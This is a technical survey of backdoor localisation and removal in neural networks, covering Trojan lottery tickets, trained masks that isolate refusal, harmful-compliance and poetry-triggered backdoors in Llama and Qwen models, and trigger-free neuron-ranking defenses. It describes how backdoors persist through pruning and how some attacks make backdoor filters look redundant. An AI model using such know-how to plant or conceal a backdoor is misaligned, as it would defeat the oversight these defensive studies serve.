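| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | clean-label | 9.6% (48.6) | 99.8% (14.0) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | coloured | 33.6% (83.3) | 100% (15.0) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | coloured | 13.0%, wrong label (77.5) | 81.8% (10.6) |
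| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | coloured | 13.7% (6.4) | 66.9% (67.8) |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR-100 | coloured | 13.8% (149.9) | 98.7% (132.7) |
| ResNet-18, Restricted ImageNet | coloured | 9.8%, wrong label (13.9) | 98.7% (193.1) |

The ticket gave the right label every time. DenseNet-100 has the lowest attack success rate (ASR), and the last two rows are weaker in other respects. On CIFAR-100, the ticket's trigger was hardly smaller than the full network's, although pruning everything except the backdoor should have made the shortcut much easier to find. A less heavily pruned subnetwork, which still classified ordinary images, gave a trigger less than half that size (63.0) with an ASR of 83.3%. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 therefore came before the backdoor was isolated, but similar partly pruned subnetworks gave poor triggers on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet.

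### Does the ticket always answer with the target class?

The winning ticket's two scores are close to those of the digit classifier that always outputs "7". The trigger might have no effect on the ticket, which could classify 94.49% of all images as class 1 and reach 11.38% clean accuracy by getting about a third of the rest right. Or the ticket might classify almost every image as class 3 until the trigger appears. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the ticket outputs class 1 without the trigger, so their figures fit both cases.

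Heavily pruned networks do collapse onto a single class. In *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning* (2025), a network pruned to 90% sparsity put over 99.4% of its inputs in one class. Pruning a layer makes its outputs vary less from image to image, and the loss compounds from layer to layer. If each layer keeps 90% of the variance, 25 layers keep 7%, and the final outputs are almost the same for every image. The network in that paper was not retrained after pruning. Chen and colleagues retrained theirs between rounds of pruning, though the ticket they measured was not retrained after the last round.

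The poisoned data also makes collapse onto the attacker's class more likely. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If the 500 poisoned images come evenly from all ten classes, relabelling leaves 5,450 images in class 1 and 4,950 in each of the others. A network too small to learn anything about the pictures would make the fewest training errors by always predicting class 1.

Several results count against complete collapse. When the search for a trigger started from 100 real photographs instead of noise, the ticket still needed a patch of size 40.4. A network that classified every photograph as class 1 should need almost no patch, unless the optimisation required extra confidence. The same procedure on a network trained without poison produced patches of between 240 and 476 for the ten labels, none of them suspiciously small. Random pruning never produced a Trojan ticket, but it might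 have if any ruined network could pass for one. The clean-label attack does not change the class sizes, yet its ticket gave an excellent trigger.

So the ticket probably responds to the trigger. It may still be strongly biased towards class 1, because even a network that gives the target label to 80% of photographs without the trigger would need the trigger to give that label to the rest. It is unknown how much of the 94.49% comes from the trigger.

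The 99.6% for the recovered trigger is similarly hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues pasted the patch onto test images and counted how often the network predicted the target label, but they do not say which network they used. If it was the full backdoored network, the ticket preserved real information about the trigger. If it was the ticket itself, a bias towards class 1 would raise the number, and the comparison with 48.0% would be between two different networks.

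One result hints that the recovered triggers were tested on the ticket rather than the full network. Chen and colleagues also searched subnetworks that had lost both their clean accuracy and the backdoor. With ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, this produced triggers for the wrong labels. Their success rate was 18.7% when the attacker's patch was in the bottom left corner, and between 52% and 64% in the other settings. A 5-by-5 patch recovered from such a subnetwork, and aimed at a class with no backdoor, seems unlikely to fool the full network that often. The rates would be easier to explain if the patch was tested on the subnetwork and the subnetwork already favored that class. Running the recovered triggers on the full network would settle this and takes almost no computation.

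### What the mask locates

Even a perfect ticket may not show where the original network stores its backdoor. Iterative pruning resets the weights and retrains them in every round, so after 34 rounds the surviving weights have values they never had in the suspect network. They show where a much smaller network trained on the same data stores the backdoor.

One-shot pruning avoids most of this because it prunes the trained network only once. Chen and colleagues found that it also produces winning Trojan tickets, which is the better evidence that the original large weights carry the trigger. Iterative pruning worked when it removed 10% or 20% per round, but not when it removed 40%.

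They also conclude that the mask's pattern encodes the backdoor more than the weights' values do, because the ASR fell when they trained the ticket for ten more steps. This seems backwards, since the extra steps changed the values and left the mask alone. If the mask held the backdoor, the ASR should have stayed high, especially since the extra training used poisoned data, which should have reinforced the backdoor.

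It is also an open question what a ticket preserves on ordinary tasks. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies networks so small that the features they must learn are known in advance. Measures based on those features predicted the final solution better than measures based on raw weights, so knowing which weights survived pruning may reveal little about what they compute.

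### Cost and access

Chen and colleagues describe their method as "free" because it needs no clean data, but it does need the poisoned training set, which an outside inspector rarely has. The intended users are organisations that publish models and can rerun the training. Removing 20% of the remaining weights per round, the method takes about 34 training runs to reach 99.95% sparsity, each with up to 200 passes through the data. This takes little compute for ResNet-20 but is infeasible for a large language model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pruning slows the process and leave larger models to future work.

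Research on lottery tickets has not solved this problem. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) accepts that winning tickets are common but concludes that they have not become practical, because nobody has a good way to identify them before training. The paper quotes Frankle himself as saying he no longer recommends the topic.

### Later tests on larger models

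No direct replication of the Quarantine result appears to have come out by late 2026. In the closest test, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Because the models had learned the backdoor from a small amount of data, they expected it to disappear before general ability, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. They removed attention heads, whole MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers), the smallest weights, or random weights, and tracked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

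| Backdoor | Pruning | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing harmful requests | none | about 21% | about 58% |
| Stops refusing harmful requests | half the attention heads or MLP layers | 7% to 10% | 43% to 45% |
| Stops refusing harmful requests | half the individual weights, from the full model | about 2% | about 30% |
| Gives very negative answers | none | 46% | 58% |
| Gives very negative answers | half the heads or MLP layers | about 26% | about 44% |
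| Gives very negative answers | 90% sparsity | 61% to 81% | 24% |

The refusal backdoor weakened faster than general ability, as expected. The negativity backdoor followed the Quarantine pattern, with high attack success in a model that scored no better than chance on the exam. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the negativity backdoor is at least as widely distributed as general ability.

The two attacks may differ mainly in how much they require of the rest of the model. The first succeeds only if the model writes a usable answer to a harmful request, so serious damage lowers the ASR whether or not the backdoor is intact. The second needs only text that another model rates as strongly negative. Its ASR rises from 46% to as much as 81% as the model breaks down, which looks more like damaged output than a stronger backdoor. The intact models were negative without the trigger in at most 3%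 of answers, but Hughes and colleagues give no such figure for the pruned ones. As in the always-the-target problem, the high ASR could therefore come from models that give negative answers with or without the trigger. An attack on an image classifier with a fixed target label requires even less of the model, so that is where collapse is easiest to mistake for a surviving backdoor.

Moderate pruning also often leaves both behaviours in place. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) plants clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. It then prunes inactive neurons as *Fine-Pruning* does, allowing clean accuracy to fall by up to 4 points. Attack success barely changed in most cases. *Temporal Poisoning* attributes this to the network having to learn the trigger with the same neurons it uses for ordinary images. The result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding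 that a backdoor can withstand pruning, but if this explanation is right, there may be no level of pruning that leaves only such a backdoor.

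## Training a mask to separate the backdoor from normal behaviour

Magnitude pruning picks weights by their size, regardless of what they do. An experimenter who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, so they can instead keep or remove each unit according to how it affects the network's response to triggered and ordinary inputs. There are $2^n$ possible masks for $n$ units, which is too many to test one by one. Researchers therefore freeze the network's weights and train the mask by gradient descent, which reduces error in small steps and is also how the network was trained.

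### From a score to a switch

Gradient descent needs numbers that can change a little at a time, and a switch has only two positions. Each unit $u$ therefore gets a score $z_u$, which can be any number. A sigmoid function squeezes the score into a value between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that value into a switch:

$$m_u = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_u}}, \qquad \hat{m}_u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_u > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

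The network multiplies the unit's output by $\hat{m}_u$, so the unit is on whenever its score is positive.

Multiplying by $m_u$ directly would make the threshold unnecessary, but a fractional mask can rescale units as well as remove them. In the three-neuron network, mask values of 0.6 for A and 0 for B lower the yellow square's score to 0.9 and stop the attack. Rounding the 0.6 up to 1 brings the score back to 1.5, and the attack works again. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses binary masks because free scaling could change the function that the network computes.

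The threshold creates a different problem. A tiny change in the score almost never flips the switch, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, describe a workaround called the straight-through estimator. It applies the threshold when computing the network's output but ignores it when computing gradients. Yu and colleagues write it as

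$$m_u^{\text{ste}} = m_u + \text{sg}(\hat{m}_u - m_u)$$

where $\text{sg}$ treats whatever is inside it as a constant. The value of the expression is $\hat{m}_u$, but its derivative is that of $m_u$. The resulting gradient is biased, and Bengio and colleagues can vouch for its sign only when there is a single layer of such switches. The case for using it in deep networks is that it tends to work.

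The last ingredient is a penalty on size, without which nothing would push superfluous units off. If $g_u$ is the derivative of the behaviour loss with respect to the unit's switch, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of all $m_u$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_u} = (g_u + \lambda)\, m_u (1 - m_u)$$

Take a neuron with a score of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.01 and, to invent the rest, $\lambda = 1$ and $g_u = -0.2$. One update goes as follows:

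1. The sigmoid gives $m_u = 0.55$. This is above 0.5, so the neuron is on.
2. The negative $g_u$ means that the neuron helps a little. The penalty outweighs it: $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$.
3. The slope of the sigmoid is $0.55 \times 0.45 \approx 0.248$, so the gradient is about 0.198.
4. The new score is $0.2 - 0.01 \times 0.198 \approx 0.198$.

The neuron is still on, and the network's output has not changed. After about a hundred similar steps, the score falls below zero and the neuron turns off. With $g_u = -1.5$, the score would have risen instead. A neuron that is off still receives a gradient, so its score can rise again if the network needs the neuron.

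The starting score affects the size of the training steps. In their main text, Yu and colleagues describe starting the scores near infinity so that the mask changes nothing at first. But even at a score of 10, the slope of the sigmoid is only about 0.00005, which would make the step above about 5,000 times smaller. Their appendix gives a starting score of 0.2, which is presumably what they used.

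Other methods add randomness. Csordás and colleagues add noise to each score before the threshold, so a weight with a 90% chance of being on is off in 10% of draws. They use four to eight draws per step, which tests each weight both on and off long before its score reaches zero. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) avoids the straight-through estimator by stretching a noisy sigmoid to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clipping it to between 0 and 1. This gives many values of exactly 0 or 1 and usable gradients in between.

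Every variant trains all the scores together, which helps when neurons can substitute for each other, as A and B can in the three-neuron network. A mask trained to stop the attack keeps incurring a loss until it turns off both neurons.

### Which units to switch

Yu and colleagues allow four kinds of unit. They count every output of every weight matrix as a neuron, including those inside attention. Llama-3.1-8B then has roughly the following numbers of units:

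| Unit | Number in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Layer | 32 |
| Attention head | 1,024 |
| Neuron, in this broad sense | 1.4 million |
| Weight | 8 billion |

Large units are easier to interpret, but removing a whole layer also removes everything else the layer does. Csordás and colleagues prefer to mask single weights because a neuron may simply carry signals for different computations, each using different weights. They trained a small network to do two separate additions, feeding it one pair of numbers at a time, and then trained a weight mask for the first addition. The masked network got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second. Inverting the mask, which keeps only the weights it had switched off, gave 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second. The two additions therefore used largely separate weights, which the original mask alone could not have shown.

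Bhaskar and colleagues mask the connections between a model's components. CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion weights, has 3.88 million of these connections. When they cut a connection, they replace the activation it carried with one from a slightly altered input, rather than with zero, so that the next component still receives numbers in its usual range.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) applies the masks of Yu and colleagues to guard models, which screen text for harmful content. The masks act on attention heads and MLP neurons. Training them takes little compute even for large models, because only the scores need training. One GPU with 80 GB of memory is enough.

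A backdoor need not correspond to a particular set of any of these units. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose makers used pretraining to plant a nine-token Latin trigger that switches the output from English to French. The trigger's signal travels through the middle layers in a subspace (a set of directions in activation space) that the model's ordinary language processing does not disturb. Because a direction usually combines many neurons, two signals can run through the same neurons and stay separate, in which case no mask over neurons can isolate one of them.

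This may also explain an apparent conflict with *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, which compares the ten attention heads that matter most for the trigger with the ten that matter most for the output language, in three sizes of the same model family. The two lists share three to six heads, which gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) between 0.18 and 0.43. The shared heads can still pass on different signals for the trigger and the output language.

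### Two masks trained together

Yu and colleagues train two masks at once on a frozen backdoored model $F$. One should leave a clean subnetwork $F_c$, which works normally even when the trigger is present. The other should leave a small circuit $F_b$ that carries out only the backdoor. The behaviour of each has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F_c(x), F(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F_c(\hat{x}), F(x))\big]$$

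$$\mathcal{L}_b = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F_b(x), F(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(F_b(\hat{x}), \hat{y})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is small when an output is close to its target, $\hat{x}$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $\hat{y}$ is the output the attacker wants. The clean subnetwork should produce the full model's output for $x$ whether it is given $x$ or $\hat{x}$. The circuit should produce $\hat{y}$ when the trigger is present, and the minus sign rewards it for departing from the full model's output for $x$ when the trigger is absent.

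A third loss covers size and overlap:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_u \big( m_u^c\, m_u^b + 0.5\,(1 - m_u^c) + 5\, m_u^b \big)$$

The training penalty is 1 for each neuron that both masks keep, 0.5 for each neuron missing from the clean subnetwork, and 5 for each neuron in the backdoor circuit. These penalties should keep the clean subnetwork almost complete and the circuit tiny.

The circuit's loss, $\mathcal{L}_b$, does not rule out a subnetwork that refuses every prompt. Such a subnetwork satisfies both parts of the loss because it gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs and departs from the normal answer on ordinary ones. It is the language-model equivalent of the classifier that always answers "7". Yu and colleagues checked for this problem and found that their refusal circuits gave the attacker's output on almost none of the prompts without the trigger.

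The losses require the trigger and the attacker's output, so the method can study a known backdoor but cannot search for an unknown one.

### What removal achieved

Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in Qwen3-8B. The first is the refusal after a nonsense phrase. The second makes the model comply with harmful requests when the letters "cf" appear anywhere in the prompt. The third makes it assign news articles to the wrong category when they are written as poetry, so the trigger is a style, not a fixed wording. Each pair of masks took about half an hour to train, with 100 passes over 100 examples and a learning rate of 0.01. The researchers then tested the clean subnetwork on the dataset that had supplied the training examples and on a different one.

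| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, other dataset | Arithmetic | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% | 72.5 → 72.0 | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Llama | harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 72.6 → 70.9 | 69.4 → 67.9 |
| Llama | wrong category | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% | 73.8 → 73.3 | 69.7 → 66.4 |
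| Qwen | refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 80.3 → 86.3 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Qwen | harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 86.1 → 82.8 | 76.1 → 74.6 |
| Qwen | wrong category | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% | 88.9 → 86.5 | 77.2 → 76.3 |

Of the six backdoors, the refusal backdoor in Llama was removed most completely, and the headline figures come from it. The poetry backdoor in Llama was removed least completely, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 30.1% on the other dataset. Some of that may be ordinary misclassification, since poems are harder to classify than news articles.

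The ASR could also be 0% because the model still refuses, but in wording that the ASR misses. Yu and colleagues check for this with ROUGE, which scores how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. For triggered prompts from the other dataset, Llama's score rose from 3.5 to 45.5 after the removal, close to the 44.9 of the original model, which never had the backdoor. The model therefore seems to answer again.

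Yu and colleagues' claim that the clean subnetwork preserves general ability "perfectly" is slightly too strong. MMLU scores fell in five of the six cases, by up to 3.3 points, while the reported uncertainty is only 0.3 to 0.5 points. In Qwen, planting the refusal backdoor lowered the arithmetic score from 90.0 to 80.3, and removing it raised the score to 86.3, so the mask may also have removed some of the damage from fine-tuning.

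These sets are far smaller than the set of neurons that changed. The backdoors came from LoRA fine-tuning, which adds a low-rank update to whole weight matrices and so alters nearly every neuron in them. Selecting only the neurons that changed would therefore have narrowed the search very little.

The small sets may not be unique, because with about 1.4 million scores per mask and 100 examples, many different masks could minimise the losses equally well. Success on a second dataset shows that the removal generalises, but another run might still select different neurons. Yu and colleagues do not report how much repeated runs agree.

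### Heads, and a mask that broke the model

For the refusal backdoor in Llama, Yu and colleagues also tried other units and a run without the straight-through estimator. Before they removed anything, the attack success rate was 100% on both datasets, and the ROUGE score for triggered prompts was 2.9.

| Units in the mask | Removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, other dataset | ROUGE, triggered | Arithmetic | MMLU |
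|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.42% | 0% | 0.4% | 52.7 | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| Heads | 3.61% | 6.6% | 14.4% | 63.4 | 72.9 | 68.1 |
| Heads and MLP neurons | 1.37% of heads, 0.59% of neurons | 0.8% | 1.6% | 74.6 | 65.1 | 67.5 |
| Neurons, no straight-through estimator | 0.10% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 25.9 |

The mask in the last row broke the model and did not locate the backdoor, as Yu and colleagues conclude. It removed the fewest neurons of any mask in the table, and no attacks succeeded on either dataset. But the model cannot do arithmetic, its exam score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its answers share no words with the references. If this run also started with scores of 0.2, rounding the mask after training probably caused the damage. Without the threshold, every neuron would have begun training at 55% of its normal strength, and the scores would have adapted to that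 weakened network. Rounding would then have returned nearly all the neurons to full strength, in a combination that was never tried during training.

The head mask removed 37 of Llama's 1,024 heads. It harmed general ability the least, but some of the backdoor still worked, which suggests that part of it is in the MLP layers. This run had no loss term for the backdoor circuit's output, so the result is only about removing the backdoor.

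In the earlier *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by testing them one at a time. They inserted each head's average activation from triggered prompts while the model processed an ordinary prompt, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output became. They then switched off the heads with the largest effect, and report that removing about 3% of heads can cut the ASR by over 90%.

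Switching off heads was much less effective against the fixed-refusal backdoor. *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal* (2026) reproduces figures from the original experiments in which switching off 32 heads left an ASR of 69.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 90.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen, switching off only 16 heads left a lower ASR of 82.4%.

The trained mask did far better with a similar number of heads, but the comparison is rough because the models and triggers differ. One likely reason for the gap is that the ranking measures whether a head can help activate the backdoor, while removal depends on whether the backdoor still works without that head. The ranking also scores each head separately, so it doesn't show which heads would compensate for the loss of others.

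### How separate is the backdoor circuit?

Isolating the refusal backdoor takes more neurons than removing it, and the other backdoors follow the same pattern. All six circuits that Yu and colleagues isolated reached an ASR of 100% on their own, and all were much larger than the sets whose removal stops the attack:

| Model | Backdoor | Removed to stop it | Kept to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | refusal | 0.42% | 1.7% |
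| Llama | harmful compliance | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| Llama | wrong category | 0.14% | 8.9% |
| Qwen | refusal | 0.18% | 6.8% |
| Qwen | harmful compliance | 0.13% | 3.2% |
| Qwen | wrong category | 0.08% | 1.2% |

The two circuits for harmful compliance had even higher ASRs than the full models they came from, which scored 90.6% and 85.6%. Ordinary safety training presumably still prevented some harmful answers in the full models, and the isolated circuits had lost that restraint. The circuits therefore do not exactly reproduce what happens in the full models.

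Practically every neuron in the backdoor circuit is also in the clean subnetwork, although Yu and colleagues conclude from the small overlap between the two that the backdoor is "orthogonal" to normal abilities. For the refusal backdoor, the overlap has a sparsity of 98.30% in Llama and 93.25% in Qwen, so it contains 1.70% and 6.75% of all neurons. The circuits themselves contain only 1.7% and 6.8%. Their appendix shows the same pattern for the other backdoors. Across all three, the circuits have sparsities from 91.1% to 98.8%, and the overlaps have sparsities from 91.18% to 98.85%.

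Csordás and colleagues have a measure for this situation, the intersection over minimum:

$$\text{IoMin}(P, Q) = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{\min(|P|, |Q|)}$$

The overlap score is 0 when two sets share nothing and 1 when one contains the other. For the refusal backdoor, it is about 1.00 in Llama and 0.99 in Qwen.

The overlap also doesn't show whether the backdoor is entangled with normal behaviour, because the clean subnetwork is so large that the overlap is almost fixed in advance. In Llama, the clean subnetwork keeps 99.58% of all neurons. If someone picked 1.7% of the network's neurons at random, they would expect nearly all of them (1.69% of the network) to fall inside it. The circuit could avoid the clean subnetwork only by fitting into the 0.42% of neurons that the clean mask removed, and it is four times too large.

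A more informative comparison would use two small circuits, one for the backdoor and one for an ordinary task. Bhaskar and colleagues compared CodeLlama-13B's circuits for solving logic problems when prompted with an instruction and when prompted with worked examples. Each circuit kept less than 0.04% of the model's connections, so almost no overlap would be expected by chance, but they shared 62.7% of the connections in the smaller one. The shared part also performed well above chance when run by itself.

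Retraining offers weak evidence that the circuits were located correctly. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned only the refusal circuit on clean data, leaving 98% of Llama's weights untouched, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0%. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning also reduced it to 0%, and scored 68.8 on arithmetic, compared with 68.4 for fine-tuning only the circuit. Yu and colleagues do not report retraining a random 2% of the weights, which might have worked just as well.

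The overlap figures for Llama are also puzzling, because the clean subnetwork contains nearly the whole refusal circuit but does not refuse, while the circuit by itself always does. The clean mask removed 0.42% of the neurons to stop the backdoor. Allowing for rounding, at most about 0.06% of the neurons can be in the circuit but missing from the clean subnetwork, so at least six in seven of the removed neurons are outside the circuit.

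Perhaps the trigger's signal has to pass through the few neurons in the gap, and most of the 0.42% were unnecessary. Or the circuit may produce the refusal by a route that the full model does not use and that became available only when the mask switched off the other 98.3% of the neurons. Running the circuit without the neurons that the clean mask removed would help decide between the two. If the circuit stopped refusing, those few neurons would be the best candidates for the backdoor's location. If it still refused, its route would not depend on the neurons that the full model needs for the backdoor, and the 1.7% would be poor evidence of where the full model stores it.

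## Finding suspect neurons without knowing the trigger

Yu and colleagues needed the trigger to train their masks. An inspector who has downloaded a suspect model usually has only its weights and a small set of ordinary inputs with correct labels, perhaps a few hundred images. They can still rank the neurons if backdoor neurons differ from the rest in a way that can be detected without the trigger. Each method below starts from a guess about that difference, and almost all are for image networks.

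### Scores from 2018 to 2024

The oldest guess is that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues run clean images through the network, score each neuron in the last convolutional layer by its average activation, and prune from the lowest score upwards. The first neurons pruned respond to nothing, so removing them changes neither ASR nor clean accuracy. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so ASR drops. Pruning then reaches neurons needed to classify clean images, and the inspector stops when accuracy falls. Fine-pruning then retrains the remaining network on clean data.

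In the three-neuron network, A and B are silent on every plain sign, so the method removes exactly the right two. But in the three real networks that Liu and colleagues tested, ASR collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Many of those neurons were idle and had nothing to do with the backdoor. An inspector who can't measure ASR has no way to tell which ones mattered.

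In 2021, Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked instead for neurons that cause errors when someone slightly changes their weights. They multiply each neuron's weights $w$ by $1+\delta$ and its offset $b$ by $1+\xi$, and choose the changes that do most damage on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

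$L$ is the classification loss, $n$ the number of neurons and $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed. Suppose a trigger detector receives 1.0 from the ordinary features of a stop sign and has an offset of −1.2 (invented numbers). The sum is negative, so the neuron is silent. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the input can rise to 1.4 and the offset can shrink to −0.72, so the neuron fires without the trigger, with an activation of 0.68. In the backdoored networks that Wu and Wang perturbed, most of the resulting errors were predictions of the attacker's target label, whereas a clean network's errors went to some other class.

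To turn this into a pruning rule, they train a mask $m$ that keeps the loss low both with and without the perturbation:

$$\min_{m\,\in\,[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m\odot w,\ b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\ (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The method then prunes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a small amount of data is enough to train the mask. With 500 clean images, the method lowered the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points on average.

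Channel Lipschitz pruning needs no images at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a small trigger can flip the output only if some neuron reacts strongly to a small change in the picture. A neuron's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in the image. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, it is at most

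$$\|w_k\| \prod_{i<l} \|W_i\|$$

where $\|W_i\|$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can lengthen a list of numbers. All neurons in a layer share the product, so ranking them requires only their own weights. The method prunes neuron $k$ if $\|w_k\|$ exceeds $\mu + u\,s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation within the layer and $u$ is a setting.

This method fails on the three-neuron network. The weights 1.5, 1.5 and 4.0 have a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 1.18. With $u = 1$ the threshold is 3.51, so the method removes the number detector and keeps the backdoor. It works only if the backdoor neurons have the larger weights. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found that backdoor filters usually have larger weights than clean filters that matter equally for ordinary images. But some advanced attacks, including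 DFST and LIRA, can produce backdoor filters with weights so small that the filters look redundant. Li and colleagues also found filters whose removal harms both the backdoor and normal classification, and no ranking of whole filters can separate the two functions in those cases.

Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, started from two failures of adversarial neuron pruning. With only ten clean images, the perturbed neurons no longer favoured the target class, and in a small network, pruning whole neurons cost too much accuracy. Their method masks single weights, with values anywhere between 0 and 1, and builds a substitute for the trigger:

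$$\min_{m\,\in\,[0,1]^d}\Big[\alpha\, L(x;\ m\odot\theta) + \beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau} L(x+\Delta;\ m\odot\theta) + \gamma\,\|m\|_1\Big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is one pattern, added to every image, that causes as many errors as possible within a size limit $\tau$. The mask is trained so that the network ignores this pattern. But $\Delta$ can be any pattern that fools the network, including one that exploits a weakness no attacker planted. A mask full of intermediate values also shrinks weights without identifying which neurons are suspect.

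The 2024 method makes the network forget its ordinary task. Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, train it to get clean images wrong until accuracy is down to about 10%, then add up how far each neuron's weights have moved:

$$\text{change}_k = \sum_i \big|\theta_{k,i}^{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{k,i}^{\text{backdoored}}\big|$$

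Lin and colleagues argue that training a network to forget clean images exposes the backdoor because backdoor neurons are already the most active ones on triggered inputs. In their account, the easiest way to ruin clean predictions is to strengthen these neurons further until they overwhelm the normal signal. The neurons that changed most were also mostly those that changed most when Lin and colleagues trained the network to forget the backdoor itself.

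They checked the ranking against Zheng and colleagues' trigger-activated change, which is the average distance between a neuron's outputs on the same image with and without the trigger. Computing it therefore requires the trigger. At every cut-off, the unlearning score matched the ranking by trigger-activated change better than fine-pruning, channel Lipschitz and adversarial neuron pruning did. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because a neuron can respond to the trigger without being needed for the attack. Antoun and colleagues found such components in language models.

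The neurons with the highest scores also contribute substantially to accuracy on clean inputs. For four attacks, Lin and colleagues set suspect weights to zero until the attack success rate was nearly zero. Removing whole neurons reduced clean accuracy from 91–93% to 70–76%. Removing only the weights that had changed most within those neurons reduced it to 81–83%. Retraining then restored accuracy to about 91%. The method was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, possibly because the backdoor neurons' weights then change less.

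### How the methods fare in each other's tests

Most of these papers evaluate a method by the ASR that remains after the repair, and the results vary widely between papers. The table gives the remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 for three attacks. BadNets adds a patch to the image, Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and SIG adds a faint wave pattern without changing any labels.

| Repair | Tested by | BadNets | Blended | SIG |
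|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Wu and Wang | 5.3% | 65.4% | 0.3% |
| Fine-pruning | Lin and colleagues | 57.1% | 99.3% | 26.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Wu and Wang | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Lin and colleagues | 5.9% | 84.9% | 36.4% |
| Channel Lipschitz | Lin and colleagues | 77.5% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Unlearning score, then retraining | Lin and colleagues | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
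| Retraining only | Lin and colleagues | 1.5% | 96.1% | 2.4% |

In its inventors' tests, adversarial neuron pruning completely removed the Blended backdoor. Three years later, another test found that it barely weakened the backdoor, even with more clean images. The networks and attack settings differed, and Zheng and colleagues had already criticized the method for needing careful tuning. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't do that tuning, because it requires knowing the attack success rate.

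The last row shows that retraining with no search for suspect neurons did as well against BadNets as the full unlearning method. Across all eight attacks that Lin and colleagues tried, retraining alone left an average ASR of 34.8%, compared with 36.5% for adversarial neuron pruning. A low ASR after repair is therefore poor evidence that a method found the right neurons, particularly if the repair includes retraining.

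### Invertible masks and later work

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, try to separate the two behaviours more explicitly. Each neuron gets two trainable numbers between 0 and 1, $a$ and $s$, which together determine its value in a mask and in an inverse mask:

$$\text{mask} = S(a) + s\,S(1-a), \qquad \text{inverse mask} = S(1-a) + s\,S(a)$$

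$S$ is a steep sigmoid that pushes values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1. The extremes give three kinds of neuron:

| $a$ | $s$ | Mask | Inverse mask | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | on | off | clean task |
| 0 | 0 | off | on | backdoor |
| any | 1 | on | on | shared |

The shared neurons are necessary because a plain split would leave two networks that each lack part of every layer. As the inspector has no triggered inputs, the method makes its own:

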